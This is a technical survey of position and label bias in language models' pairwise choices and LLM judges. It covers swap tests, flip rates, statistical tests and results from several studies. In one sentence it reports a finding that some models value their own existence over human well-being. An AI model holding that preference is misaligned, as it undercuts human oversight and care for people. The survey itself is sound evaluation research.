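# Position and order bias in language models' pairwise choices

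## Pairwise choices and how position can enter them

Researchers often question a language model by showing it two options and asking it to pick one. The model's choice depends on what the options contain, but it can also depend on which option comes first and which is labeled "A" or "B". Regardless of content, a model with position bias tends to pick an option because of where it appears, and a model with label bias tends to pick one because of its label.

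Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked GPT-4o whether it would rather receive $3,000 (option A) or a car (option B), and told it to reply with only the letter. GPT-4o answered "A", the money. When they swapped the options, it again answered "A", which now stood for the car. Asking in only one order would have suggested that GPT-4o preferred whichever option was listed first. But when the sum was $10,000, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car in both orders.

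The behaviour has not disappeared with newer models. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a dilemma between two values, 20 times in each order. It answered "B" all 40 times, so the value it chose depended entirely on the order. On the same dilemma, another Anthropic model, Fable 5, chose the same value 93% of the time, changing its letter when the options swapped places. Won and colleagues ran both models through Anthropic's command-line client. When they accessed Opus 4.8 in other ways, it stuck to one letter on fewer dilemmas.

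### What pairwise choices are for

A forced choice is a prompt that shows two options and accepts only one of them as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices for preference elicitation, which means inferring what a model prefers from its choices. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions. From the letters the models answered with, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number representing how much the model values it. They used these utilities to support large claims, including that some models value their own existence more than human well-being.

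The other common use is judging, in which a language model, called a model judge, is asked which of two texts is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described the usual arrangement in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. Model judges have spread quickly as a substitute for human raters, who are slow and expensive. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe model judges as the dominant way of evaluating language models, with hundreds of documented industrial systems using them.

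A judge model can score answers one at a time, which leaves no order to be biased about, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Split and Merge*. Developers still use pairwise comparison because single scores have other problems. Zheng and colleagues warn that one-at-a-time grading may miss small differences between two answers, and that the scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Li and colleagues found that a judge's scores on one numerical scale did not map neatly onto its scores on another. Pairwise comparison distinguishes answers more finely, but it requires more questions, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, and somebody has to choose the order within each pair.

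A judge that may declare a tie is not strictly making a forced choice, but an analyst can count a tie as half a win for each side and treat the data in the same way.

A more important difference is that experimenters can compare a model judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same answers, but they have no independent way to know whether GPT-4o would rather have the car. When they elicit preferences, their main check is whether the model's answers agree with each other, and the most basic form of agreement is making the same choice when the order of the options changes. Li and colleagues define a judge as consistent if its verdict on two answers to a question stays the same after the answers swap places. The same requirement applies when a model chooses between the money and the car.

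### A simple model of the choice

A small formula makes it possible to say how much of an answer comes from content and how much from order. Call the two options x and y. The chance that the model picks x is

- s(d + b) when x comes first,
- s(d − b) when x comes second.

Here s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero and approaches 100% for large positive numbers and 0% for large negative ones.

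Here d is the utility gap, how strongly the model favours x over y on content alone. It is zero if the model favours neither and negative if it favours y. The order bonus, b, is the advantage that the first-listed option gets from its place and label. When x comes second, y gets the bonus, so b counts against x. A negative b means that the second option has the advantage, as with Opus 4.8's preference for "B". In the usual prompt the first option is also labelled "A", so b combines the effects of place and label unless an experiment separates them.

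Both quantities are on the log-odds scale. A sum of 0 means even odds, a sum of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a sum of 2 means about 7.4 to 1. The table gives some examples. Its last column is the first-pick rate, the share of answers in which the model chooses the option listed first, when each order comes up equally often.

| Utility gap d | Order bonus b | x chosen when first | x chosen when second | First-pick rate |
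|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 27% | 84% |

In the second row, the model has no preference and a bonus of 1 for the first option. In the fourth, it has a preference of 1 and no bonus. An experimenter who always lists x first sees the model choose x 73% of the time in both cases and can't tell them apart, because a single order reveals only the sum d + b. The two cases give different results only when the options are swapped.

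The formula builds on Bradley and Terry's 1952 proposal that each item in a set of comparisons has a score and that the difference between two scores, d, determines the odds of one beating the other. Davidson and Beaver added a term for order within the pair in 1977. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the extended version to model judges and give each judge its own order bonus. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve based on the normal distribution instead, but its shape is close to the logistic one and the choice between them makes no difference here.

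*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logistic form but multiplies the difference in quality between two answers by a sensitivity for each judge. A judge with low sensitivity has a small d even when one answer is clearly better, so a modest b can sway its choice. To make b easier to interpret, the paper converts it into the judge's net preference for the first slot when both answers are equally good, which is the share of first picks minus the share of second picks. This preference is 46 percentage points for b = 1 and 76 for b = 2.

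Some real judges have a much larger position bias than the table shows. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model, chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on pairs that it saw in both orders. If b were the same for all of those judgments, it would have to be at least 4.6. The second answer would then need a content advantage of the same size, equivalent to odds of about 100 to 1, to have an even chance of being chosen.

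There is good evidence that the extra term for order improves the model. Liu and colleagues fitted the model with and without order terms on four sets of judgments, then predicted held-out judgments. Including order lowered the prediction error, measured by log loss, by 14% to 23%.

The formula is still a simplification, chiefly because it treats b as fixed. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room, in four tiers of quality. All three models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, so b changed sign with the quality of the options. The tier at which it did so differed between models. It is safer to treat b as depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of content than on the model alone.

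### Temperature

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it selects one. A setting called sampling temperature controls the selection. At temperature 1, the software samples according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between those probabilities, and at temperature 0 the software takes the most probable piece.

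For a model that replies with a single letter, temperature T divides the log-odds, so the chance of picking x becomes s((d + b)/T) when x comes first and s((d − b)/T) when it comes second. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the sampled reasoning can also change the choice, and the division no longer holds exactly. With a gap d of 0.5 in favour of x and an order bonus b of 1, a model at temperature 1 picks x 82% of the time when x comes first and 38% when it comes second. The average, about 60%, still favours x. At temperature 0 the model always picks x in the first order and never in the second, so the average is exactly 50% and no longer shows the preference.

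Near temperature 0, the model picks x when listed first if d + b is positive, and x when listed second if d − b is positive. If |d| is larger than |b|, both expressions have the same sign and the model picks the same content in both orders. If |b| is larger, it picks the same position in both orders, so the content it picks changes. GPT-4o's answers about the car fit this pattern, with a gap larger than the bonus for "A" at $10,000 and $1,000 but not at $3,000. The answers alone do not establish that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000, since any gap smaller than the bonus would have produced the same two letters.

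Yin and colleagues give an example of this. Option a is worth 5 to the model, option b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a boost of 0.2. Without randomness, the model always picks the first option (5.2 against 5.1 when a is first, 5.3 against 5 when b is first), so across both orders it picks each option half the time, although b is better. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, the model picks a 62.5% of the time when a comes first, but picks b 87.5% of the time when b comes first. Across both orders it now picks b 62.5% of the time, which shows its small preference for b.

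Their experiment with colours followed the same pattern. At temperature 0, in each of the twelve combinations of model and quality tier, the model chose the same position at least 98% of the time. From these results alone, every model would have appeared to have no preference among the colours in a tier. Mazeika and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1.

Low temperature also makes a biased model look dependable. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. But a judge that always chose the first answer would repeat its verdict every time. In their own tests of 21 judges at temperature 0, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability of 0.95 or more, while their first-pick rates were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from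 50%. Repeating a question in the same order measures the randomness of sampling, but not b.

### How judge builders learned of the effect

Two papers from the spring of 2023 made position bias widely known among people who build model judges. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a judge score the answers that two chat models, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, gave to 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 66 of the 80 questions. As a judge, GPT-4 favoured the first answer instead and gave conflicting verdicts on 37 questions. The prompt had told the judges not to let the order affect them.

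The same paper contains early evidence that b matters most when d is small. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna-13B with Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker model, its verdict changed with the order on only 4 of the 80 questions. Changed verdicts were common where GPT-4's scores for the two answers differed by a point or less, and rare where they differed by three or more.

In a paper published a month later, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate two answers to each question, so that the answers would be close in quality, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that this was a hard test, because even a person would struggle to choose between some of the pairs. When GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it preferred whichever came first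 and each time explained that the winning answer was more detailed. Its explanations gave no sign that order had played a part. They suspected that the bias came from the training data or from the models' left-to-right processing of text, but left the question open.

People show similar effects. Yin and colleagues list primacy (a pull towards the first option) and recency (a pull towards the last) among the known distortions of human judgment. Mazeika and colleagues say they average over both orders because order effects are a well-known source of bias in experiments on human subjects.

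## Measuring the bias by swapping the order

A single order cannot separate d from b, so the swap test presents every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and compares the two answers.

### Running the test

The experimenter runs the same prompt template twice for each pair, once with x first and once with y first, and changes nothing else. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of how reliable model judges are on individual items, tested both answer orders with each of three grading rubrics on some of its benchmarks. A changed verdict there is evidence of order bias only if the rubric stayed the same.

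Each prompt should go to the model several times in each order. Norman and colleagues ran their prompts three to five times and turned off response caching, which stores the first reply to a request and returns a copy for each repeat instead of generating a new one.

For every request, the experimenter saves the model's raw text, which option came first, and the label on each option. The raw text is worth saving because a program that extracts the letter can misread a refusal or a hedge, and nobody can detect these errors from the extracted letters alone.

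The next step is to map each answer back to the option it stands for, since "A" means x in one order and y in the other. If the experiment records probabilities instead of letters, and the model gives probability p to the first-listed option after the swap, then it gives x probability 1 − p. Without this step, a model that always answers "A" looks consistent, and a model that always prefers x appears to reverse its preference on every pair.

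A benchmark's layout can also distort its scores. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges' verdicts depend on the prompt, always put the correct answer first. That layout alone gave most judges a perfect consistency score of 1.000. The corrected version shows every item in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" is right exactly half the time.

Some experimenters randomise the order of each pair instead of showing both orders. This keeps the bias from helping one candidate on average, and it still gives a usable first-pick rate. But it can't show whether a particular pair would have come out differently in the opposite order.

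### Four possible results for a pair

With one answer per order and no ties, every pair falls into one of four cells.

| Cell | Answer when x comes first | Answer when y comes first | Content chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| x twice | x | x | same |
| y twice | y | y | same |
| First twice | x | y | changes |
| Second twice | y | x | changes |

The last two cells are position locks: the model returned the same place both times, so the content changed. The common measures all come from these cells:

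- flip rate = first twice + second twice
- first-pick rate = 50% + (first twice − second twice) / 2

A pair in "x twice" or "y twice" contributes one first pick and one second pick, so it pulls the first-pick rate towards 50%. The rate differs from 50% only if one kind of flipped pair outnumbers the other.

An experiment in *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, from the documentation of pairwiseLLM, a software package for comparing texts with language models, shows why both measures are necessary. The developers formed all 190 pairs from 20 short passages about the difficulty of grading writing. In 2025 they asked a range of models which passage in each pair was better, presenting each pair in both orders. They published only summary rates, but the cell counts can be calculated from these because there were 190 pairs and 380 answers. The models ran without a separate reasoning mode,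 except for DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons before answering. These are the results for four of the models under one prompt template.

| Model | Flipped pairs | First twice | Second twice | Flip rate | First-pick rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 30 | 1 | 16.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 0 | 31 | 16.3% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 11.6% | 44.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 14 | 8 | 11.6% | 51.6% |

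DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o have the same flip rate but favour opposite positions. Pooling their answers hides the bias, giving a first-pick rate of 49.7% even though each model flipped on about one pair in six. The same cancellation can happen within one model if it favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others.

Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also had the same flip rate, but all of Opus's flips were toward the second option, while Haiku's went in both directions.

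Norman and colleagues summarise position bias as the distance of the first-pick rate from 50%, ignoring the sign. DeepSeek-R1 scores 7.6 points and GPT-4o 8.2, but these scores don't show that the two models are biased in opposite directions. The flip rate is always at least twice this distance, so a judge with a first-pick rate of 60% must flip on at least 20% of pairs, and may flip on many more.

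*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies with models making the comparisons, found that the direction of one model's lean changed between studies. Its flip rate was similar in two of them, at 8.8% and 8.5%. In the first, it leaned towards the second-listed statement by 3.6 percentage points, while in the other it had almost no lean, 0.3 points towards the first-listed.

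### Position consistency and preference fairness

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) use three measures of their own, two of which can be calculated directly from the cells. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same content in both orders. If the judge always picks a winner, position consistency is 100% minus the flip rate.

Preference fairness is meant to show which place a judge favours. Earlier studies reported the share of flips that went to the first place, but Shi and colleagues objected that this exaggerates the bias of consistent judges. A judge that flips on 2 pairs out of 100, both times to the first place, would score 100% for favouring the first place. Preference fairness instead counts the pairs where the judge chose the first place in both orders and the pairs where it chose the second place in both orders, then multiplies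 each count by its share of all flips. It subtracts the first product from the second and rescales the result to run from −1 (the judge always chose the first place) to 1 (the judge always chose the second place).

Because the two shares in the formula add up to 1, the multiplication drops out and leaves the difference between the counts. After rescaling, preference fairness is the "second twice" share minus the "first twice" share, or −0.02 for the judge with two flips. This equals twice the result of subtracting the first-pick rate from 50%, so a first-pick rate of 60% becomes a preference fairness of −0.2. A score near 0 therefore has the same weakness as a first-pick rate near 50%, since opposite flips cancel in both.

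### An example from Mazur's benchmark

Lech Mazur (2026) built the LLM Position Bias Benchmark after GPT-5.4 kept favouring one position in his everyday comparisons. The benchmark contains 193 pairs of short stories. For each pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each made the same small requested change to one original story, which produced two nearly identical versions. Mazur then showed both versions to 27 judge models in both orders, without showing them the requested change. The judges rated each version from 1 to 7 and either named a winner, declared a tie or answered that they had too little information to decide.

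In the first release, on 21 April 2026, the median model switched its choice when the order was reversed in 45% of the pairs where it named a winner both times. On average, models picked the first story 63% of the time, and being first raised a story's rating by 0.26 points on the 7-point scale. Mazur has since updated the table.

GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and Grok 4.20 in non-reasoning mode had similar flip rates on decisive pairs, 66.3% and 64.8%, but their first-pick rates were 82.3% and 65.8%. If every pair received two decisive answers, the flip rate is the share of pairs where the model picked the option shown first both times plus the share where it picked the option shown second both times. The difference between those shares is twice the first-pick rate's distance from 50%, so both shares can be calculated from the two rates.

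| Model | Sum of the two cells | Gap between them | First twice | Second twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3 points | 64.6 points | about 65 points | about 1 point |
| Grok 4.20 non-reasoning | 64.8 points | 31.6 points | about 48 points | about 17 points |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's flips come from picking the first option in both orders. About a quarter of Grok's come from picking the second option both times. These proportions are approximate because some answers were ties. *Ingest* (2026), an independent description of the repository's files, notes that one results file lists flips to the first and second place separately, so exact figures are available there.

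When Grok picked the second story in both orders, it could have been by chance. If it had no opinion about any of the stories and picked the first one at random 65.8% of the time, it would pick whichever story came first in both orders on 43% of pairs and whichever came second on 12%, for a flip rate of 55%. The observed rate is ten points higher, a hint that Grok leans toward the first position on some pairs and the second on others. The benchmark can't settle this because its 10,422 answers include only one for each model, pair and order, with no repeats from which to estimate randomness.

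The 45% flip rate also may not hold outside this benchmark. Its stories are nearly identical, which pushes d towards zero, where b matters most. The benchmark is therefore good at exposing b, but its flip rate is a poor predictor for pairs that really differ in quality. All the edits came from the same two models, and Mazur did not give the same pairs to human readers.

### Separating wavering from bias

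A model that samples its answers can change its mind with no help from the order. Take a pair with a utility gap of 1 and no order bonus. The model picks x 73% of the time in either order, so two independent answers disagree 39% of the time. The swap test would report a flip rate of 39% for a model with no position bias. (A model answering by coin toss would reach 50%.)

Repeating each prompt in the same order shows how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone. Let p be the chance that the model picks x when x comes first, and q the chance that it picks x when x comes second. Then:

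- two answers in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the order;
- two answers in opposite orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is the expected flip rate.

Subtracting the average same-order disagreement from the flip rate leaves (p − q)². If order has no effect, p equals q and the remainder is zero. If d and b are both 1, for example, p is 88% and q is 50%. The expected flip rate is then 50%, the same-order disagreement is 35.5%, and the remaining 14.5 points are due to order. Because the remainder is a square, biases in opposite directions do not cancel when averaged over pairs. The remainder doesn't show which position the model favors, so the first-pick rate is still needed.

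*JEV versus LLMs* reports that when 493 identical requests were replayed, the same option won 98.6% of the time. Sampling alone would therefore produce a flip rate of about 1.4%, compared with the 8.8% and 8.5% measured when the order was swapped. If the replayed requests were typical, order accounts for roughly 7 points of each rate.

Repetition stability, the third measure in Shi and colleagues' paper, captures the same thing. It is the share of repeats that gave the most common answer to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Shi and colleagues used three repeats at temperature 1 on a sample of their pairs, and treated a high score as a precondition for interpreting the other two measures. High scores are easier to reach than they appear, because with two options and three repeats, at least two answers must agree. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.67, and a coin toss averages 0.75. At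 a score of 0.95, two runs of the same prompt disagree about 10% of the time, which is enough to produce a 10% flip rate without any position bias. Shi and colleagues are right that scores this high rule out randomness as the main cause of large flip rates, but randomness could cause most of a 15% flip rate.

"Flip" has a second meaning. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI judges to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The flip rate, defined as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6%. Because the order changed at random between trials, this figure combines random variation with the effect of order and cannot be compared with Mazur's 45%. Temperature 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it, so experiments at temperature 0 still need some repeats.

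### Ties and refusals

A pair with a tie or a refusal in either order does not fit any of the four cells. Mazur leaves such pairs out of the flip rate and reports the share of decisive pairs next to it. In his April table, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 19.8%, but named a winner in both orders on only 54.9% of pairs. Those flips make up about 11% of all pairs. If it had been forced to choose and had flipped on every undecided pair, its flip rate would have been 56%. MiMo may be less sensitive to order than the other judges, or it may give ties or refusals where order would have mattered.

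Format failures can do the same. Shi and colleagues measured a position consistency of 0.92 for Gemini 1.5 Flash on one benchmark where 96% of its judgments had failed, and marked the result as invalid. An experimenter should report undecided pairs as a fifth group, with ties, refusals and unreadable answers counted separately, and check whether they are more common in one order. Removing the tie option prevents ties, but the model then has to answer even when it has no preference.

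### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a first-pick rate of 55%, which corresponds to an order bonus of 0.2 for a model with no preference between the options. An ordinary binomial test, which treats every answer as independent, needs about 780 answers, or 390 pairs each asked in both orders, for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

But the two answers about a pair are not independent. If the model firmly prefers x, it always picks the first place once and the second place once, which adds no noise to the first-pick rate. The current version of pairwiseLLM therefore uses the exact form of McNemar's paired test. This test ignores the consistent pairs and checks whether the flipped pairs divide evenly between "first twice" and "second twice", as they would if all flips came from wavering. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*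 (2026), a guide to using language models to label research data, also recommends McNemar's test for order swaps.

The choice of test can change the conclusion. For Claude Opus 4.5, the binomial test gave a p-value of 0.027, which is weak evidence. But all 22 of its flips went to the second position, and if flips were random, the chance of a split that uneven would be less than one in a million.

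The number of pairs required depends on the flip rate f. A first-pick rate of 55% means a gap δ of 0.10 between the two flip cells, and the usual approximation is

n ≈ (1.96√f + 0.84√(f − δ²))² / δ².

| Flip rate | Pairs needed to detect a first-pick rate of 55% |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 80 |
| 20% | about 155 |
| 30% | about 235 |
| 45% | about 350 |
| 65% | about 510 |

The exact test can need around ten more pairs. A pilot run gives a rough value for the flip rate, f. If f is unknown, 400 pairs are enough for any rate up to 50%.

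These numbers assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share an option are not independent. The 190 pairs in the pairwiseLLM experiment came from only 20 passages, so an odd feature of one passage affects 19 pairs. The experiment therefore provides less information than 190 independent pairs would. The experimenter can use new options for each pair, or estimate the uncertainty by resampling options instead of pairs.

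The pairwiseLLM developers also warn against treating a non-significant result as evidence that bias is absent. Claude Haiku 4.5's split of 14 to 8 is not significant, but the 95% interval for its first-pick rate runs from about 49% to 54%, and the shared passages make the true interval wider. Reporting the interval shows readers how large a bias the test could have missed.

Repeating the same few pairs is no substitute for testing more pairs, because it only measures those few more precisely. Repeats are necessary when the question is about one particular pair. With 50 answers, at least 33 must fall on the same side before a binomial test can distinguish the split from a coin toss. Yagubyan found that a majority vote of 11 repeats matched the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability on average, and that the least stable questions needed 15.

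## How large the bias is when models act as judges

Published flip rates for model judges range from 2% to 79%. Differences between models explain part of that range, but the same model can flip on 2% of pairs in one study and 47% in another. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the pairs tested.

### Answers to ordinary questions

The broadest measurements come from Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They turned off or cut short the written reasoning of models that normally reason before answering, so the results mostly describe verdicts given with little or no reasoning. They measured the first-pick rate on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers that human experts had also judged. For 17 of the judges, they also measured the flip rate on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, which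 has 350 pairs of answers with labels showing which one is objectively correct.

The judges' first-pick rates differed from 50% by a median of 4.5 percentage points. The smallest difference was 0.2 points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the largest was 19.2 points, for Alibaba's small open model Qwen 3 8B. The table shows eight of the judges.

| Judge | Distance from 50%, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Correct on JudgeBench |
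|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 points | 13.7% | 19.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 points | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 points | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
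| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |

Across all 17 judges, the average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, flips were rare among judges that usually found the correct answer and common among those that often missed it. Even when a pair has a clear winner, the two answers seem close to a judge that can't see why one is right.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in wide production use, were the two judges with repeatability above 0.95 and bias above 10 points. Norman and colleagues recommend checking that a judge with such high repeatability has a bias below 10 points before calling it reliable. This limit is lenient, because a judge with a first-pick rate of 59% would pass even though it must change its choice on at least 18% of pairs when the order is swapped.

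The figures in the first column of the table may be unreliable. By the same arithmetic, Qwen 3 8B should flip on at least 38% of the MT-Bench pairs. Its reported flip rate is half that, and nine of the 17 judges fall below their minimum in the same way. The most likely cause is ties, which MT-Bench judges are allowed to declare. If the first-pick rate is a share of all verdicts, including ties, a judge with no position bias that calls 10% of pairs a tie will pick the first answer 45% of the time. It would then appear to have a bias of 5 points, more than the median judge. The flip rates are safer to rely on here, and they support the conclusion about Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench and the second highest on JudgeBench.

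### Nearly identical texts

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) has the newest measurements, which cover pairs of almost identical texts. For each of 981 published machine-learning papers, a language model inserted one methodological flaw into a copy of the experiment plan, such as more tuning for one method than for its rival. The plans are about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text. A judge saw both versions, in both orders, and had to pick the sounder one.

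Claude Opus 4.6 picked the original plan in 66% of its answers, but it picked the original in both orders on only 43% of the 1,858 pairs. It flipped on 871 pairs (47%), meaning it was right in one order and wrong in the other. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each flipped on 14% of pairs. Even Claude Opus 5, one of the two best judges in the study, flipped on roughly one pair in six.

A judge that always picks the first plan will be right whenever the original comes first, so these one-order successes might have been luck. To check, Ebadian and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 4.7, the reasoning behind 8,781 of them and a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of cases, the judge had identified the changed detail and correctly explained the harm it did. In nearly all the rest, it had identified the right detail but given a different explanation. For Opus 4.6, the share with the correct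 explanation was 92%.

These judges could evidently see the flaw, and their answers fit a real gap d in favour of the original and an order bonus large enough to overturn it. But the audit covered only the order in which the judge was right. In the other order, a judge sometimes argued the opposite. One model called it a red flag that the tampered plan left failures out of a win rate, then praised the same step as the right solution when the plans were swapped. The two plans differ in little besides the edit, so almost any explanation of a choice would have to discuss it. A detailed and correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that order did not affect the verdict.

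Order also had effects that the flip rate doesn't measure. Among pairs that a judge got right in both orders, several models reported lower confidence and produced longer reasoning when the original came second. This pattern was strongest in the Opus models.

The flip rates in this study are high partly because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders, which excluded many of the pairs on which judges are stable. Human reviewers also disagreed with some of the labels. From their verdicts, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, but the share was only 66% among the reviewed pairs that all three of the strongest judges had failed. In pairs without such a flaw, the edited plan may be a reasonable alternative, which would leave d close to zero.

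Scoring each plan separately, with no order involved, made every model worse at telling the plans apart, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

A second study, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), made four versions of each chatbot answer in 258 conversations, placing an advertisement in a different position each time and adjusting its wording to fit the surrounding sentences. Eight judges compared the versions two at a time, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once unmarked. For each pair, they answered six questions, including which version read more smoothly, which advertisement they would be more likely to click, and which version they preferred overall. They could also answer "tie".

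Ai and colleagues report a swap error, the share of verdicts that don't follow the content when the two versions swap places. It averaged 31.4% across the eight judges, ranging from 24.4% for Grok 4.1 to 44.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each judge answered once per order, so these figures include random variation from sampling as well as the effect of order.

The size of the bias depended as much on the question as on the judge. With marked advertisements, GPT-5.4's swap error was 12.7% when it was asked which version read more smoothly and 51.6% when it was asked which advertisement it would be more likely to click. A model can compare how two passages read, but it doesn't click on advertisements, and the text gives it little basis for choosing one.

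### Long texts

The highest flip rates come from long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at temperature 0, one of them both with and without reasoning. One set, WP-Bench, has 526 pairs of creative writing that average about 3,500 tokens per text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other, MA, has 180 pairs of medical review articles of about 4,800 tokens each, and judges had to decide which article showed more insight. A pair counted as inconsistent when the judge chose the same position in both orders (a position lock).

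| Judge | Flip rate, WP-Bench | Flip rate, MA | Agreement with human preference, WP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% | 61.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 58.4% |
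| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% | 51.1% |

The last column averages over both orders, and random guessing would score 50%. None of the judges scored much higher than that, and their agreement with the experts on MA ranged from 41% to 57%, so they could barely tell which text was better.

The most stable judge was not the most accurate. When a judge's verdict flips with the order of the answers, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so flips contribute 31 points to DeepSeek V4 Flash's 58.4%. Assuming no ties, DeepSeek must therefore have agreed with the human preference on about 72% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict twice. The same calculation for Kimi K2.6 gives 57%. DeepSeek has a strong position bias but otherwise matches human preferences fairly well, while Kimi is consistent but often disagrees with them.

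There is fairly good evidence against text length as an explanation for the bias. When Chen and colleagues sorted the pairs by length, the accuracy of four strong judges did not fall on the longer creative texts and showed no clear trend on the medical ones. GPT-4o-mini also flipped much less on the longer medical articles than on the stories. The advertising pairs produced a swap error above 30% even though their answers were only about 200 words long. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of length directly with 15 judges and over 150,000 judgments, and found that position bias was only weakly related to the length of the answers and prompts. However, their answers were short, and Chen and colleagues sorted accuracy by length rather than flip rates, so an effect that appears only at several thousand tokens remains possible.

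### Why close pairs flip more

Three judges appear in both the study by Norman and colleagues and the two studies of nearly identical texts. The table gives their flip rates, with the swap error averaged over marked and unmarked advertisements.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Advertisements | Research plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 31.0% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 27.9% | 13.9% |
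| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 24.5% | 16.1% |

The main difference between the settings is how similar the paired items were. The answers in MT-Bench come from different chatbots and often differ plainly in quality, while the plans and advertisements were built to be nearly the same. The settings also differed in other ways, such as reasoning effort. The judges of research plans reasoned at high or maximum effort, but Opus 4.6 still had the highest flip rate in the table.

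The formula from the first section shows how much this alone can change the flip rate. A judge at temperature 0 flips whenever b is larger than the absolute value of d. If b is 0.5 and the gaps in a set of pairs follow a bell curve centered on zero, the judge flips on 4% of the pairs when the standard deviation of the gaps is 10, and on 38% when it is 1, even though its bias is the same.

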